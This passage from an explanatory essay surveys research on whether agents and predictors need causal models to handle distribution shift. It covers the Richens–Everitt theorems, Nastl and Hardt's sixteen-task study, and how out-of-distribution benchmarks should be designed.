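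The method is not reliable in general, though. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that it works only under certain conditions, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version can miss the invariant rule even when the input is just two bits, one for the digit and one for the color. Invariance alone is also too weak a requirement, because a model that always guesses 0 would meet it by being right about half the time in every environment.

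### Agents that adapt to every shift

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent of any design must have learned a causal model if it performs well under enough distribution shifts.

The agent observes some variables in its environment and makes one decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and on the environment, but the decision does not affect the environmental variables that matter for the payoff. Diagnoses and forecasts are usually like this. The agent's regret is the expected payoff of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy.

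The theorem requires low regret under a very large set of shifts. These include every local intervention, which changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or switching yes to no. They also include mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a particular treatment and must assess their risks without trial and error.

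For almost all tasks of this kind, the choices of an agent with zero regret are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the payoff. The exceptions are special cases, such as tasks in which a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average. If the regret is small but not zero, the agent's choices identify an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow roughly in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

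The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Recall the two worlds with identical records of X and Y. Making X occur leaves the probability of Y at 0.5 if a hidden factor causes both, but raises it to 0.82 if X causes Y. Suppose an agent that sees neither variable bets on whether Y will occur, and wins one point if it is right. An experimenter tells it that Y will be prevented with probability q, and that otherwise X will be made to occur. The probability of Y is then

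(1 − q) × P(Y | do(X)).

The agent should bet on Y while this exceeds 0.5. If X causes Y, the agent should switch its bet when q reaches 0.39, because 0.61 × 0.82 is about 0.5. If the hidden factor causes both X and Y, the agent should switch as soon as q rises above zero. The experimenter can therefore calculate P(Y | do(X)) from the switching point. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch early or late, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.86, a range narrow enough to tell the two worlds apart. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures to recover the whole causal model, including relations between variables that the agent never observes.

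The proof does not show that the agent stores or consults a causal graph, since an enormous table with the right choice for every shift would also meet the condition. But someone could use that table to work out the effect of any intervention on the relevant variables, so it would be more than an associative substitute. The theorem also does not guarantee that training can produce such an agent. If the training data fit two causal models that call for different decisions, as the causal hierarchy theorem allows, the agent needs other information to choose between them.

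### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and eventually reach. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another is fixed. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

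An observer can then work out the probability P of any transition from the agent's choices. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The error in the estimate of P is then at most 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate would still reveal P to within 0.07 if it kept that rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps. An agent that is reliable only on short goals reveals P much less precisely.

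In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might have a lever that sometimes releases a ball. The robot will pull it 100 times, but must first commit to getting either more than k balls or at most k. If the lever works 30% of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k is around 30. An observer can estimate how often the lever works from the switching point, and a longer series of pulls makes the estimate more precise. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

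These probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, but they can leave out the mechanism. An agent that could only flip the switch on the gear toy could achieve any goal involving the gears without knowing whether one gear drove the other. If somebody removed a gear, the agent would need that knowledge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

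### Competence on only some shifts

Nobody has shown that a current language model meets the conditions of either theorem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "robustly capable" if its policy is optimal under every distributional shift, and notes that training usually covers far fewer shifts. In one example, a weather program learns that a wind gauge has jammed and always reads "no wind". A robustly capable program would stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. It would also have to respond equally well to any other fault and to any change in the weather itself.

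An agent can perform perfectly under many shifts without a causal model. In the digit example, following the color is the best policy whenever the color predicts the label more than 75% of the time, however common each digit is. A program that always followed the color would have zero regret under all of those shifts. Its policy would never change, so an observer could not use it to tell whether the color causes the label or the reverse.

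Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they have not proved which part. A simulation in the 2025 paper gives some support to a similar idea about agents that can achieve only some goals. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and all the agents failed completely at some goals, so the error bound was uninformative. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. An agent may therefore reveal a good model without being competent at every goal, at least in a small, fully observable environment.

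Failures are also hard to interpret. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate model may still choose badly because it plans badly. The perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not meet the conditions of the theorem about goals, which requires competence at many different goals in the same environment. The games do require many steps under fixed rules, but each level sets only one goal.

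### Sixteen tasks where causes alone did worse

If causal relations are more stable than other associations, predictions based on causes should stay more accurate in new populations. Nastl and Hardt tested this in 2024 on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research and other expert advice to sort the features by causal role. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They called obesity "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain.

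In all 16 tasks, programs that used every available feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the populations they had trained on and in new ones. Using only causes did not reduce the drop in accuracy from the training populations to new ones. In seven tasks, programs that used only causes did little more than predict the most common outcome every time. Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome, and in all five, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy in new populations. Invariant risk minimization and similar methods did not beat standard programs that used the arguably causal features.

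Part of the explanation is that the causal programs used very few features. In two hospital tasks, Nastl and Hardt counted only five of 7,491 features as causes. But the broader, arguably causal set contained 1,445 features in those tasks, and it did not beat the full set in any of the 16 tasks. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory but suggest its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. The theory requires that the data include all the direct causes and that the mechanism stay the same. They note that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

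In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. For many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth in the income task, the relation to the outcome changed noticeably in the new population, while for many of the other features it barely changed. This suggests that some of the supposed causes were misclassified or that unmeasured factors affected both them and the outcome. The stable relations also explain why the other features helped. In artificial data, Machlanski and colleagues found that using all the features was better when every relation stayed the same, and using only the cause was better when the other relations changed sign.

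A predictor that knows the causal model can still use effects as well as causes. Doctors, for example, diagnose diseases from symptoms, which are effects. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example about skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom depends on skin tone, so its relation to the disease changes, while another may be equally informative in both populations. A doctor with a good causal model would keep using the second symptom. Likewise, in the digit table, the person who knows the causal model and the change uses the color whenever it helps. Nastl and Hardt's results are evidence against restricting a predictor to causes. They do not conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which the agent can use everything it observes and knows what has changed.

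The results show that a program can handle many ordinary shifts without any explicit causal knowledge. In a theoretical analysis, Kostin and colleagues find that such knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. They assume a learner has several candidate predictors from old data and a few examples from the new population. The number of new examples it needs to choose reliably between the candidates is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in their errors. When the shift is small, the candidates' errors differ little, and the learner may need so many new examples that the causal knowledge saves no effort.

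There is also some evidence for causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal structure to construct new features without discarding all the others. Its developers tested it on data they had changed while deliberately keeping the causal mechanisms intact, which favors a causal method. Its performance fell only a third to a quarter as much as that of the best correlation-based methods. On American census data, where nobody controlled the shift, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance in other states or a later year. One of the correlation-based methods did worse than the unprocessed features in two of the three comparisons.

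### Can broad training cover the shifts?

The programs in these studies learned from a few populations at most, while language models learn from text about a very wide range of situations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes the researcher Olawale Salaudeen as saying that people in the field tend to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees good performance in use.

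The digit example shows why varied training data can help. Suppose a share f of the training images had reversed colors and nothing marked them as different. The color would then predict the label in 0.9 − 0.8f of all cases. Once f exceeds about 19%, this falls below the digit's 75%, and ordinary training favors the digit. If the reversed images were marked, a program could learn to reverse its color rule for them and be right 90% of the time.

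Nastl and Hardt argue more generally that if populations differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor for one is also the best for all the others. A model trained on enough examples of every combination would therefore not need retraining for a new population. Broader training makes it more likely that a new situation is only a new mixture of familiar ones. On this view, a large language model could be reliable nearly everywhere without a causal model, because few shifts would involve unfamiliar combinations.

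But there are too many possible interventions to cover one by one. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which someone could leave alone, force on or force off, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A system that handled them all correctly would need a compact way of deriving the answers, and Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that, under its assumptions, such a system would have learned the causal model. Broad training is therefore an alternative to a causal model only if most possible interventions never occur or don't matter. Otherwise, the system may acquire a causal model through broad training.

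Records also cannot include the results of a policy nobody has tried. Murphy notes that a model can predict accurately while people act as before, but fail when they change their policy. Nastl and Hardt mention pneumonia deaths outside hospitals as a case where causal methods may help. In hospital records, a dangerous condition can be associated with a lower death rate because doctors treat patients who have it more intensively. Among patients at home, the association could reverse. Descriptions of experiments in the training text can fill only some of these gaps.

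Broadly trained models still fail on some unusual inputs. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models, and all did significantly worse on its hard out-of-distribution images than on ordinary ones. Several scored between 35% and 49%, when guessing would give 50%. Scores well below chance suggest that something in the images systematically misled the models. The models may have relied on an association that held in training but not in these images, or the test may simply have selected images that such models get wrong.

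### Which shifts a test must include

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the inputs are unlike those in training, but the process that generates the data is the same. In a correlation shift, a misleading correlation from training changes or reverses. An associative substitute can still predict well under a diversity shift. New handwriting might make the digits harder to read, but it would not affect the color rule. Stained fingers would still predict lung cancer in a city with more smokers, but not after everyone had washed their hands.

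A test that contains only diversity shifts can therefore favor the substitute. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular tests have this flaw. On these tests, models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data, which would be surprising if they were relying on harmful shortcuts. The paper's explanation is that the tests don't include the shifts that would make the shortcuts harmful. In the digit example, a test in which the color still matched 80% of the labels would rank the color rule above the digit rule, just as the training data do. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak for a test to be useful.

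Averages can hide the problem even when a test includes such cases. Suppose the color matches the label 90% of the time in four-fifths of the test images and 10% of the time in the rest. The color rule would score 74% overall and the digit rule 75%, although the color rule would be wrong on 90% of the images in the remaining fifth. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used tests for groups of examples on which models did worse the better they did on familiar data. Such a search will always find a few examples, but some of the groups made up more than half of the test's new data, and the examples in them had related content.

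A useful test for a language model would describe an intervention that breaks an association common in the model's training text. It would report those cases separately from cases where only the topic or wording is new. The test should also state the intervention clearly, because if a prompt leaves it out, a wrong answer may show only that the model lacked that information. Even someone who knows exactly how the digits, labels and colors are related cannot tell from a single image that the colors have been reversed.

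The betting procedure in Richens and Everitt's proof could serve as such a test. Researchers could describe an invented system, vary the probability that someone prevents the outcome, and find the probability at which the model switches its bet. They could then compare the effect implied by that switching point with the true effect of the intervention. A remembered phrase would help less here than on a question about whether X causes Y, because the switching point depends on the size of the effect.
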